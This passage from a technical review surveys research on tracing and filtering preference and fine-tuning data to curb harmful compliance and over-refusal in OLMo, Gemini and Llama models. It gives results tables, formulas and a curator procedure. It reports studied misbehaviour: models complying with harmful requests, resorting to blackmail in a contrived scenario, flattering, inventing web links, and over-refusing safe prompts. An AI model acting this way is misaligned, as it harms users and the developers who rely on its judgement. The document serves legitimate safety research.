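|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, before DPO | Near 0% | 53.8% | 65.2% | 14.4% |
| DPO, unmodified data | 7.63% | 72.5% | 70.9% | 6.8% |
| 30,000 random pairs filtered | 6.67% | 72.0% | 70.6% | 8.8% |
| 30,000 filtered by probing vector | 2.86% | 72.9% | 71.7% | 9.2% |
| 30,000 random pairs switched | 4.96% | 68.5% | 73.5% | 10.8% |
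| 30,000 switched by probing vector | 1.66% | 68.2% | 73.7% | 11.2% |

After random switching, the harmful response rate, GSM8K accuracy and XSTest refusals moved part of the way back to their values before DPO. The IFEval score didn't, though its changes are close to the margin of error.

The two switching runs had almost the same math accuracy and refused almost the same share of safe prompts, but the harmful response rate was three times as high after random switching. This is the best evidence that the probing vector's effect is partly specific. If switching had only made the model more cautious, the run with fewer harmful responses should also have refused noticeably more safe prompts.

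### Side effects on useful answers

Filtering had no measurable effect on mathematics or instruction following. The IFEval result is reassuring because many of the highest-ranked pairs contain detailed instructions on tone and format, and removing them could have made the model worse at following such instructions. Switching lowered GSM8K scores by about four points under every ranking, including the random one, so the drop seems to come from reversing labels in general.

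Filtering with the probing vector undid about a third of DPO's reduction in refusals of safe prompts, and switching undid more than half. A developer who looked only at the harmful response rate would prefer switching, but might lose much of the reduction in over-refusal.

XSTest is a coarse measure for such comparisons. It has 250 safe prompts, so the unmodified model's 6.8% is 17 refusals, and the 9.2% after filtering with the probing vector is 23. All 24 retrained models for which Xiao and Aranguri report XSTest scores refused more than the unmodified one, even the three trained after random filtering, which averaged 8.0%, or 20 refusals. The unmodified model's score may have been slightly low by chance. Filtering with the probing vector led to only about three more refusals than random filtering did on average.

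The researchers also tested the retrained models with two distractors of varied types per request. The trends were similar, but this test used only ten prompts.

### Removing whole source models

For each ranking, Xiao and Aranguri found the four source models with the largest share of their chosen responses among the top 3,000 pairs. They then removed every pair in which either response came from one of the four, and retrained.

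| Ranking | Share of all chosen responses written by the four models | Harmful responses | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing vector | 26% | 2.33% | 72.1% |
| Maximum over 150 vectors | 24% | 1.17% | 74.2% |
| LESS | 13% | 3.28% | 70.3% |
| Toxicity judge | 8% | 3.03% | 72.9% |

The rate of 1.17% is the lowest that any intervention achieved, but the cost in data is high. The four models removed in that run were InternLM-2.5-20B, InternLM-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-27B and GPT-4o, which together wrote about a quarter of the chosen responses. The run also dropped pairs in which they had written only the rejected response. If all 20 models contributed equally, and the two responses in a pair always came from different models, the share of pairs removed would be

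$$1-\frac{16}{20}\times\frac{15}{19}\approx 37\%$$

That is about 140,000 pairs, nearly five times as many as in the largest filtering run.

It is also doubtful that these four models caused most of the problem. They wrote 38% (1,130) of the chosen responses in this ranking's top 3,000 pairs. Removing all 3,000 pairs lowered the harmful response rate only to 4.98%, so the much larger fall to 1.17% must come mainly from pairs further down the ranking or from some general effect. Shorter training could be one such effect, because the behaviour grew gradually during training and, with a third of the data gone, DPO takes fewer steps unless the developer adds more passes.

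A run without four randomly chosen models would test this, but Xiao and Aranguri don't report one. They also report only GSM8K accuracy for these runs, not whether the models refused more safe prompts. The results are a good reason to audit responses from particular source models, but they don't yet justify deleting all those responses.

### Influence functions for each training step

Other work traces behaviour through SFT and reinforcement learning as well as DPO. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) trained three Pythia models and Llama-7B on about 100,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset. They first used SFT to train each model on the chosen responses, then trained one version with DPO and another with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a separate reward model.

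They estimated the effect of each training pair with influence functions. For a training example $z$ and a test example $z'$, the influence is

$$I(z,z')=-\nabla L(z')^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$$

where $L$ is the loss and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. A positive value means that giving the training example more weight would raise the loss on the test example. Without $H^{-1}$, this would simply be the negative dot product of the two gradients, the comparison behind LESS. The Hessian accounts for how quickly the gradient changes in each direction, but for a model with billions of parameters it is far too large to calculate. Li and colleagues therefore used an approximation called DataInf.

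Each training stage needs its own loss. For SFT, they used the usual loss on the chosen response, and for DPO the loss on the whole pair. PPO has no fixed training responses, so they calculated influence on the reward model that guides it. Each test example was also a pair, made up of the model's responses before and after the stage being studied.

Toxicity changed little overall because fewer of the chosen responses were highly toxic (5.7%, according to a toxicity detector) than of the rejected ones (8.6%). SFT copies the toxic chosen responses too, but the contrast in DPO and PPO usually favours the less toxic response. A toxic chosen response can therefore be harmful in SFT but useful in DPO. This supports ranking DPO pairs by the difference between the ratings of the chosen and rejected responses instead of the rating of the chosen response alone.

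The models also became more likely to reveal private information that a user had told them to keep secret, mostly during DPO or PPO. Li and colleagues suggest that preference data about helpfulness makes models more likely to comply with the latest request. This resembles the OLMo models' general tendency to comply, although the team didn't measure refusal directly.

The influence scores are weaker evidence. The team picked examples that people would expect to be harmful, such as a pair in which the user asks how to steal an identity and the chosen response recommends malware. It then looked up their scores, which mostly matched intuition. This doesn't show that the scores could have found such a pair among 100,000 others. The team suggests removing such examples but didn't retrain a model without them. It also justifies the method by saying that the losses are convex. The formula requires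 them to be convex in the model's parameters, but a neural network's losses are convex only in its outputs.

### Tracing refusal through a linear model

*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) tries to identify which parts of a model's refusal a training example changes, including parts it was not meant to affect. The study used SFT examples rather than preference pairs, and the model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

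Their method first builds a simple model of refusal. They trained an SAE with 12,288 features on layer 10 and kept 75 whose activity differs between harmful and harmless prompts. If $X$ holds the activity of these features on a set of test prompts, and $Y$ the log-probability that the model responds with "I can't" to each prompt, ridge regression gives the weights

$$W=(X^{\top}X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}Y$$

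where $\lambda$ limits the size of the weights. A positive weight means that the feature predicts refusal. The researchers then took a single training step on one example and calculated how the weights would change. The step can change how active the features are ($X$) or how likely the model is to refuse ($Y$), and the method separates the two effects. They repeated this for 100 harmful requests with refusals and 100 harmless requests with answers.

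Training on an example often has effects beyond the example's subject. Training on a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog strengthened the link between refusal and violent scenes, as intended. It also strengthened the link between refusal and requests to characterise religious and ethnic groups, and weakened the link between refusal and requests about copyright permission. Crude comedy in OLMo 2's preference data could similarly affect refusals on unrelated subjects.

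The linear model describes refusal only roughly. On a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, it predicted with 69.6% accuracy whether the language model would refuse, while always guessing the more common outcome would give 68.0%.

To test whether the method helps with data selection, Habibi and colleagues retrained the model with two sets of examples removed. One set was 86 examples flagged by an overall influence score. The other was 34 refusals that two of the researchers judged to have affected none of the relevant features in the right way. The table gives the number of refusals among 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

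| Fine-tuning data | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 4 |
| All 200 examples | 97 | 38 |
| 86 removed by score | 96 | 36 |
| 34 removed after review | 96 | 28 |

Removing the 34 reviewed examples reduced over-refusal while keeping almost all refusals of harmful requests. However, it also left the training data with 66 refusals and 100 answers, and this change in balance could explain the improvement by itself. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run a control that removed random examples and that they used only one random seed.

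Filtering by the automatic score had almost no effect, perhaps because of how the score is calculated. It multiplies each change in a weight by the weight itself and adds up the results, so it is positive when an example reinforces the existing weights, whether or not that makes refusal more likely. The warthog example raised the weight of the religious and ethnic feature by 0.53. Since that weight was about −3, the change contributes about −1.6 to the score, although it makes refusal more likely. The researchers treated a negative score as a push away from refusal, so the filter may have removed some refusals that were correcting a gap.

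### A procedure for curators

These results suggest the following order of work for a developer who has the preference pairs and the SFT checkpoint:

1. Write down the refusal policy and build test sets of harmful and safe prompts before changing any data. DPO improved over-refusal in OLMo 2 while making harmful compliance worse, so measuring only one would give a misleading picture.
2. Have a judge rate both responses in every pair, rank the pairs by the difference and remove the top 3,000 or so. In OLMo 2, this more than halved the harmful response rate by removing 0.8% of the data.
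3. If a specific failure remains, collect prompts that trigger it, build a probing vector and test it by steering the SFT model. Filter in stages, since the rate fell from 5.13% at 3,000 pairs to 2.86% at 30,000.
4. Read samples from several points in the ranking. The probing vector's 30,000th pair probably matches the behaviour only weakly, and even some of the top pairs are requests that a developer might want the model to answer.
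5. Filter before trying to switch labels. Switching 30,000 pairs reduced GSM8K accuracy by about four points and increased refusals of safe prompts, while switching 3,000 had little effect.
6. Repeat each important run with another random seed, and compare it with a run that makes the same change to random pairs. Random filtering alone gave rates between 6.67% and 8.18%, and random switching produced nearly half of the probing vector's reduction.
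7. If particular source models are overrepresented near the top, audit their responses before deleting them. The lowest rate in OLMo 2 came at the price of perhaps a third of the data, and changing the training reward may be a less wasteful option.

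## Where filtering falls short and what can be changed instead

Removing 30,000 preference pairs from the OLMo 2 data cut harmful responses by up to 63%. Filtering has been much less effective against some other behaviours, either because the model had learned them at an earlier stage of training or because the examples left after filtering also taught them. Several newer methods keep all the examples and change what the model learns from them.

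### The fan-fiction cluster

Bhalla and colleagues tried to filter the pond stories out of Dolci by removing preference pairs that matched regular expressions, which search for set patterns of text. The stories seem easy to filter this way because few other texts share their vocabulary, but when DPO was repeated on their Llama model with the filtered data, it still made the model somewhat more inclined to write this kind of story.

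The researchers then adapted their clustering method to SFT data, which has no rejected responses. They found a much larger cluster of the same kind of story in OLMo's SFT data, so the model could have learned the genre before DPO began. They suggest that other preference pairs, perhaps on ordinary fan fiction, then strengthened what the model had learned.

Their experiments with planted traits, such as constant mentions of goblins, fit this account. Preference pairs alone didn't give the model a trait it hardly ever showed after SFT, unless the team changed the DPO settings in ways that damaged the model's capabilities. So they rewrote about 87,000 SFT responses to show each trait and also planted 13,680 preference pairs.

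The evidence about the fan fiction itself is thin. Unfiltered DPO raised the judge's score only slightly, and the reduction from the team's intervention wasn't statistically significant. Regular expressions also miss stories that use different words. A direct test would be to remove the SFT cluster, repeat both stages of training and see whether the score still rises.

### Habits that survive filtering in OLMo 3

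Researchers tested filtering on a wider range of behaviours in OLMo 3's SFT data. They started from the 7-billion-parameter model after mid-training, a late stage of pretraining that concentrates on mathematics, code, instructions and reasoning. They trained a LoRA on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the SFT data for OLMo 3's reasoning version. The behaviours included refusing requests, telling distressed users that their feelings are valid, presenting both sides of a question and using bold text. For each behaviour, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers to 100 questions.

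The team ranked the training examples in four ways. The first, EK-FAC, uses gradients to approximate influence functions. The second uses a probe that separates the activations of responses that strongly show the behaviour from those that show its opposite. The third compares how SFT shifted the activations on a training example with how it shifted them on test questions. The fourth uses a judge model to score each example. The team removed the top 10% or 25% of examples, retrained the LoRA and compared it with one trained after random removal. For every behaviour except refusal, removing the top-ranked examples generally worked no better than removing random ones.

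The same methods worked when the team deliberately added the data that caused the problem. The team mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Each method then removed 6,000 examples.

| Removal method | Risky examples removed | Misaligned responses after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18.72% |
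| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activation shifts | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Judge | 5,837 | 0.00% |
| Known source | 6,000 | 0.00% |

EK-FAC removed slightly more risky examples than the activation method but left twice as many misaligned responses. Either some risky examples matter more than others, or the results vary a lot between runs. The test was easy because half the data came from one plainly harmful source.

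Two further experiments suggest that the ordinary habits don't depend on a small group of examples. Training only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems, still produced many of these habits. Deleting every bold marker from the training data didn't reduce the share of responses with bold text.

The team's explanation is that SFT mostly brings out an assistant-like character that the model had already acquired in mid-training. When they gave the mid-trained model a response cut off just before a behaviour would appear, the model often went on to produce it. The exceptions were refusing requests and validating feelings, so SFT probably taught those two. This explains why filtering could remove refusal, but not why it couldn't remove validating feelings.

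In another test, refusals returned when the team supplemented the coding-only data with the 25% of examples most closely linked to refusal. Refusal therefore seems to depend on examples that a ranking can find. This could help a developer worried about overcompliance, but a careless filter could also remove the examples that teach the model to refuse.

An outside attempt to repeat the bold-text experiment got different results. Deleting the markers from the right examples did help, and the mid-trained model already used bold text in 69% of responses, versus 29% in the original experiment. The attempt was quick and may have used different questions, but it casts doubt on the most surprising result. The original experiments also used a LoRA and a small sample, so they may not predict what filtering would do in a full SFT run.

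Another researcher proposed that the cues for a habit are spread thinly across nearly all the data, in forms that no one would recognise as examples of it. This would also explain why filtering fails. Starting from a model that has seen no assistant-like text could help distinguish this explanation from the mid-training one. The team tried a version of this with OLMo 3 before mid-training. The difference between narrow and full SFT data was larger there, which gives some support to the team's mid-training explanation.

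### Replacing responses instead of dropping prompts

A filter can also fail because deleting an example leaves the model without guidance on that kind of prompt. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026) tests this by replacing responses as well as deleting them. It covers three traits of Gemini 3 Flash: distress when users repeatedly call its answers wrong, disbelief that the year is 2026, and blackmail in a contrived scenario. It does not cover overcompliance.

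The researchers took 10,000 prompts from OLMo's SFT data and trained the Gemini base model on them with different sets of responses. The model trained on responses by Gemini 3.1 Pro expressed doubt about the date and resorted to blackmail. The model trained on OLMo's original responses, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, largely did neither. Since the prompts were the same, the responses must have caused the difference. Distress depended much less on which model had written the responses.

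They then looked for small groups of prompts that mattered most. For doubts about the date, they chose the 734 prompts where Gemini's or OLMo's response mentioned a date. Training on Gemini's responses to these prompts and OLMo's responses to the rest produced the trait, and swapping the two removed it. But dropping the 734 prompts and training on Gemini's responses to the rest hardly changed the trait. They found the same for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play.

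An OLMo response to a prompt containing a date shows the model another way to behave on such prompts. If the prompt is dropped instead, the model can generalise from the rest of Gemini's responses. Google DeepMind's team doesn't know what in those responses produces the trait. It may be milder examples of the same behaviour, or a broader character that the model infers from all of them.

The equivalent for overcompliance would be to give a harmful prompt a better response instead of deleting it. Label switching in OLMo 2 was a crude version of this. At 30,000 pairs, it worked better than filtering but somewhat reduced mathematical accuracy. Writing new responses might avoid that loss, but the person or model writing them would have to follow the developer's refusal policy.

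The training stage at which a behaviour arises may also differ between developers. According to Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and SFT rather than later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team doesn't extend this to other models, and OLMo 2's distractor-triggered compliance is a counterexample because it appeared during DPO.

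### Subtracting a concept from the reward

Reward shaping keeps the examples but stops rewarding the unwanted part of them. It starts from the formula behind DPO, which links the best model $\pi^*$ to the original model $\pi_0$:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

If the reward favours an unwanted concept, such as complying with harmful requests, the developer subtracts a score for that concept:

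$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,s(x,y)$$

The score $s(x,y)$ measures how strongly the response expresses the concept, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. The score can come from a linear probe, an SAE feature or the projection of the activations onto a direction.

Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the original model assigns equal probability to an answer and a refusal. If the answer has a reward of 2 and the refusal 0, the trained model is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely to give the answer as the refusal. If the answer's compliance score is 1.5 and the refusal's is 0, setting $\lambda$ to 1 lowers the answer's reward to 0.5 and the ratio to about 1.6. With $\lambda$ at 2, the answer's reward is −1, and the refusal becomes more likely than the answer.

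DPO has no separate reward to edit, so the correction goes into the loss. Bhalla and colleagues derive this form for concept scores based on steering or prompting, and a probe's score would enter it in the same way:

$$L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta h+\lambda\left[s(x,y_c)-s(x,y_r)\right]\right)$$

where $h$ is the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. If the chosen response expresses the concept more, the extra term already accounts for part of the preference, and the model has less to learn from the pair.

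A mixed set of pairs shows how this differs from filtering. For example, a set might contain 100 pairs on harmful requests, with the answer preferred in 75 and the refusal in 25. At the start of DPO every pair has a weight of 0.5, so the total push is 37.5 towards answering and 12.5 towards refusing. If the extra term is +2 for the 75 pairs and −2 for the 25, their weights become 0.12 and 0.88. The push towards answering falls to 8.9 and the push towards refusing rises to 22.0, a net push of 13.1 towards refusing.

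Filtering out all 75 compliance-preferring pairs would leave a net push of 12.5, about the same. But if the developer raises the extra term from 2 to 3, the net push grows to about 20. Filtering can only remove the training signal toward compliance, while reward shaping can also strengthen the signal toward refusal. The calculation covers only the start of training and assumes that all updates are equally effective.

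A score for compliance in general would penalise useful answers too. When the prompt is safe, the preferred answer complies and the rejected one refuses, so the score would weaken the pairs that reduce over-refusal. The developer has to use a score that separates harmful compliance from ordinary helpfulness, or apply the score only to pairs with harmful prompts.

### Steering and inoculation prompting

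Two other methods make the unwanted behaviour more likely during training, so that the model doesn't have to learn it. Both stop once training ends.

Activation steering adds a vector for the concept to the model's activations while it processes a training response. If the vector already makes the model more likely to comply, training on a compliant response changes the model's parameters less. Developers normally use steering to produce a behaviour in a finished model, but here they use it during training to keep the model from learning one.

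During training, inoculation prompting adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and the instruction is removed at test time. To keep a model from becoming overconfident, Bhalla and colleagues trained it with an instruction to state everything with certainty and avoid hedges. The model can then learn to use the confident tone in response to the instruction instead of everywhere.

For both methods, the concept score is the change in a response's log-probability that the intervention causes:

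$$s(x,y)=\log\pi_0^{\text{with}}(y\mid x)-\log\pi_0(y\mid x)$$

where $\pi_0^{\text{with}}$ is the original model with the vector or instruction added. An instruction that doesn't make the unwanted response more likely has a score of about zero and does nothing.

The team tried reward shaping, steering, inoculation prompting and token filtering on five planted traits: goblins, cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence and avoiding conflict. All four methods could reduce the traits substantially. Token filtering, which ignores individual words that express a concept, was less reliable for traits spread over a whole response, such as formality, than for goblins, which depend on a particular word.

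Formatting was a harder test because it occurs naturally in Dolci and its elements tend to appear together. The team tried to suppress bold text, tables, emoji, dashes and horizontal lines one at a time. Reward shaping and token filtering worked best overall, but most methods also reduced elements the team hadn't targeted. SAE features caused fewer side effects but reduced the targeted element less. A compliance score could cause similar side effects if it also responds to length or a friendly tone.

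### Restoring refusals in four models

Bhalla and colleagues then tried to make their four DPO models refuse harmful requests more often than after SFT, without refusing more safe prompts or losing the gains in OLMES accuracy.

Reward shaping was the only method that came close to doing this consistently. It retained much of the accuracy gain, and the team could trade accuracy against refusals by changing $\lambda$. Filtering helped less because it could stop the model from learning to comply but couldn't teach it to refuse more. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent benefit, and often none at all, so the team left it out of the main results. It may not have helped because an SFT model trained to refuse harmful requests also refuses when instructed to comply, which would leave the concept score near zero.

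Steering failed at first too. The team had added a refusal vector while the model processed the chosen responses, to strengthen refusal. To see what went wrong, they added the same vector to the trained models at increasing strengths and measured how often the models refused. The vector had less effect on the models trained with steering than on the others. The difference was smaller, but still present, when the team calculated a new vector from the trained model.

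The model seems to have learned to work against the vector. When a preference pair favours compliance, DPO rewards the model for making the compliant response more likely, but the vector makes it less likely. The easiest solution may be for the model to weaken the vector's effect. Adding the vector on the rejected responses instead worked better and preserved more of its effect. The team argues that this version accounts for the lesson against refusing instead of opposing it. They arrived at it after the first version failed, so it needs testing on new models and behaviours.

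Goodfire's post on the same work says that a model trained on the "debugged" dataset again refuses the request about the modified gun, and that debugging improves both safety and performance. The paper is more cautious about filtering and attributes most of the repair to reward shaping. Because it changes the loss, a developer who publishes only a cleaned dataset can't pass on the benefit of reward shaping.

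The methods worked less well on behaviours tied to one kind of prompt. On average, the best intervention reduced each of the four behaviours the team predicted from Dolci, but only the reduction in invented web links was statistically significant. Goodfire acknowledges that the invented links and the flattery after nonsensical physics questions remain partly unsolved, and suggests rewriting the data.

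### Why filtering worked better in OLMo 2

The stage of training explains part of the difference. In OLMo 2, nearly all of the measured behaviour appeared during DPO, and Xiao and Aranguri filtered the DPO data. The fan fiction and many of the assistant habits appeared earlier in training. OLMo 3's compliance with harmful role-play is an intermediate case, because the SFT model already had the weakness and DPO made it worse. Filters that only cancel the effect of DPO would leave the original weakness in place. To fix it, a developer would have to change the SFT data or otherwise push the model towards refusal.

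The data responsible in OLMo 2 was also fairly concentrated, since removing less than 1% of the pairs could more than halve the harmful response rate. The OLMo 3 habits, however, returned even after training on coding problems alone. Filtering didn't eliminate OLMo 2's harmful responses either, so the two cases differ only in degree.

A third factor is how easy the behaviour is to separate from others. Refusals use similar words on very different subjects, which makes it easier to find pairs in which a refusal is the rejected response. Flattery about physics combines a general habit with a particular topic. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce flattery in general, they found that the SFT model already flattered a lot and that Dolci had few clear examples outside the physics cluster. Reward shaping reduced flattery only to about the SFT level, and raising $\lambda$ further lowered accuracy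 with no additional drop in flattery.

A playful tone was much easier to change. The model became steadily more playful as the team increased $\lambda$, but its accuracy fell roughly in proportion. So even when a concept is easy to isolate, a developer has to choose how much accuracy to give up.

No experiment varies these factors one at a time. The studies also used different models and training methods, and most of the failures involved SFT, while the success involved DPO. A better comparison would add either 1,000 blatant or 20,000 mild examples of the same kind of overcompliance to the SFT data, the DPO data or both, and apply the same filter each time.

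### Choosing a varied set of safety pairs

Preference datasets often contain many pairs that teach the same thing, which is another reason a behaviour can survive filtering. In *DOG-DPO*, Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026) combined five safety datasets totalling 259,000 pairs and asked how few of those pairs a model needs. They aim to keep a small, varied set of pairs that teach safe behaviour, rather than to remove harmful pairs.

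They represent each pair by a vector much like Xiao and Aranguri's datapoint vectors. They find the main directions in the largest dataset, add directions that occur only in the others, and describe each pair by how far it extends along each one. The length of this description, $q_i$, serves as the pair's quality score. The method then looks for a set of pairs with a large determinant of the matrix

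$$L_{ij}=q_i\,q_j\,K_{ij}$$

where $K_{ij}$ is 1 for two pairs with identical descriptions and approaches 0 as they become more different. For two pairs with quality scores of 1, the determinant is $1-K_{12}^2$. It is 0.19 if their similarity is 0.9, and 0.99 if it is 0.1, so the method prefers pairs that add something new. It builds the set one pair at a time, giving a small extra bonus for quality.

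The table compares DPO on the full dataset with DPO on 30,000 pairs (11.6% of the dataset). Robustness is the average share of jailbreaks and harmful requests that the model resisted. Utility is the average score on TruthfulQA and ToxiGen, which test truthfulness and the handling of toxic language.

| Training pairs | Llama 3.2 3B robustness | Llama 3.2 3B utility | Gemma 3 1B robustness | Gemma 3 1B utility |
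|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 52.5% | 61.6% | 41.0% |
| 30,000 random | 81.1% | 54.1% | 69.2% | 43.5% |
| 30,000 by k-means | 89.8% | 57.0% | 74.9% | 48.7% |
| 30,000 by DOG-DPO | 96.6% | 57.6% | 77.3% | 47.1% |
| All 259,000 | 97.7% | 60.3% | 74.4% | 45.9% |

For the Llama model, the selected pairs gave 95% of the robustness gain from the full data, while the same number of random pairs gave only 28%. Much of the full dataset therefore adds little once the model has seen a varied sample. If harmful pairs are redundant in the same way, a filter could remove most of the pairs behind a behaviour and still leave enough variety to teach it. Selection took less than 24 minutes, so a developer could easily repeat it. For Gemma, the paper claims the best utility among the low-compute selection methods at this size, but k-means scores higher in its table.

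Choosing pairs by quality alone worked much worse. Harmful responses to one set of jailbreaks rose from 10.5% to 25.5%, apparently because the highest-scoring pairs resembled one another. The same could happen if a developer tries to correct overcompliance by adding only the clearest examples of refusals.

Neither utility test measures over-refusal, the obvious risk of training on safety data alone. One competing method selects pairs after a trial DPO run. In a separate test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with this method resisted nearly all attacks but refused 39% of benign prompts. Zhang and colleagues report that DOG-DPO and the other low-compute selection methods avoided this over-refusal.

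DOG-DPO also does little to detect wrong labels. It squares how far each pair extends along a direction, so along the main directions, a pair labeled in favor of refusing a request looks the same as one labeled in favor of answering it. The method could therefore select a pair that favors compliance and discard a similar pair with the opposite label as redundant. Before using DOG-DPO on data like OLMo 2's or Dolci's, a developer would have to check the labels on harmful requests.
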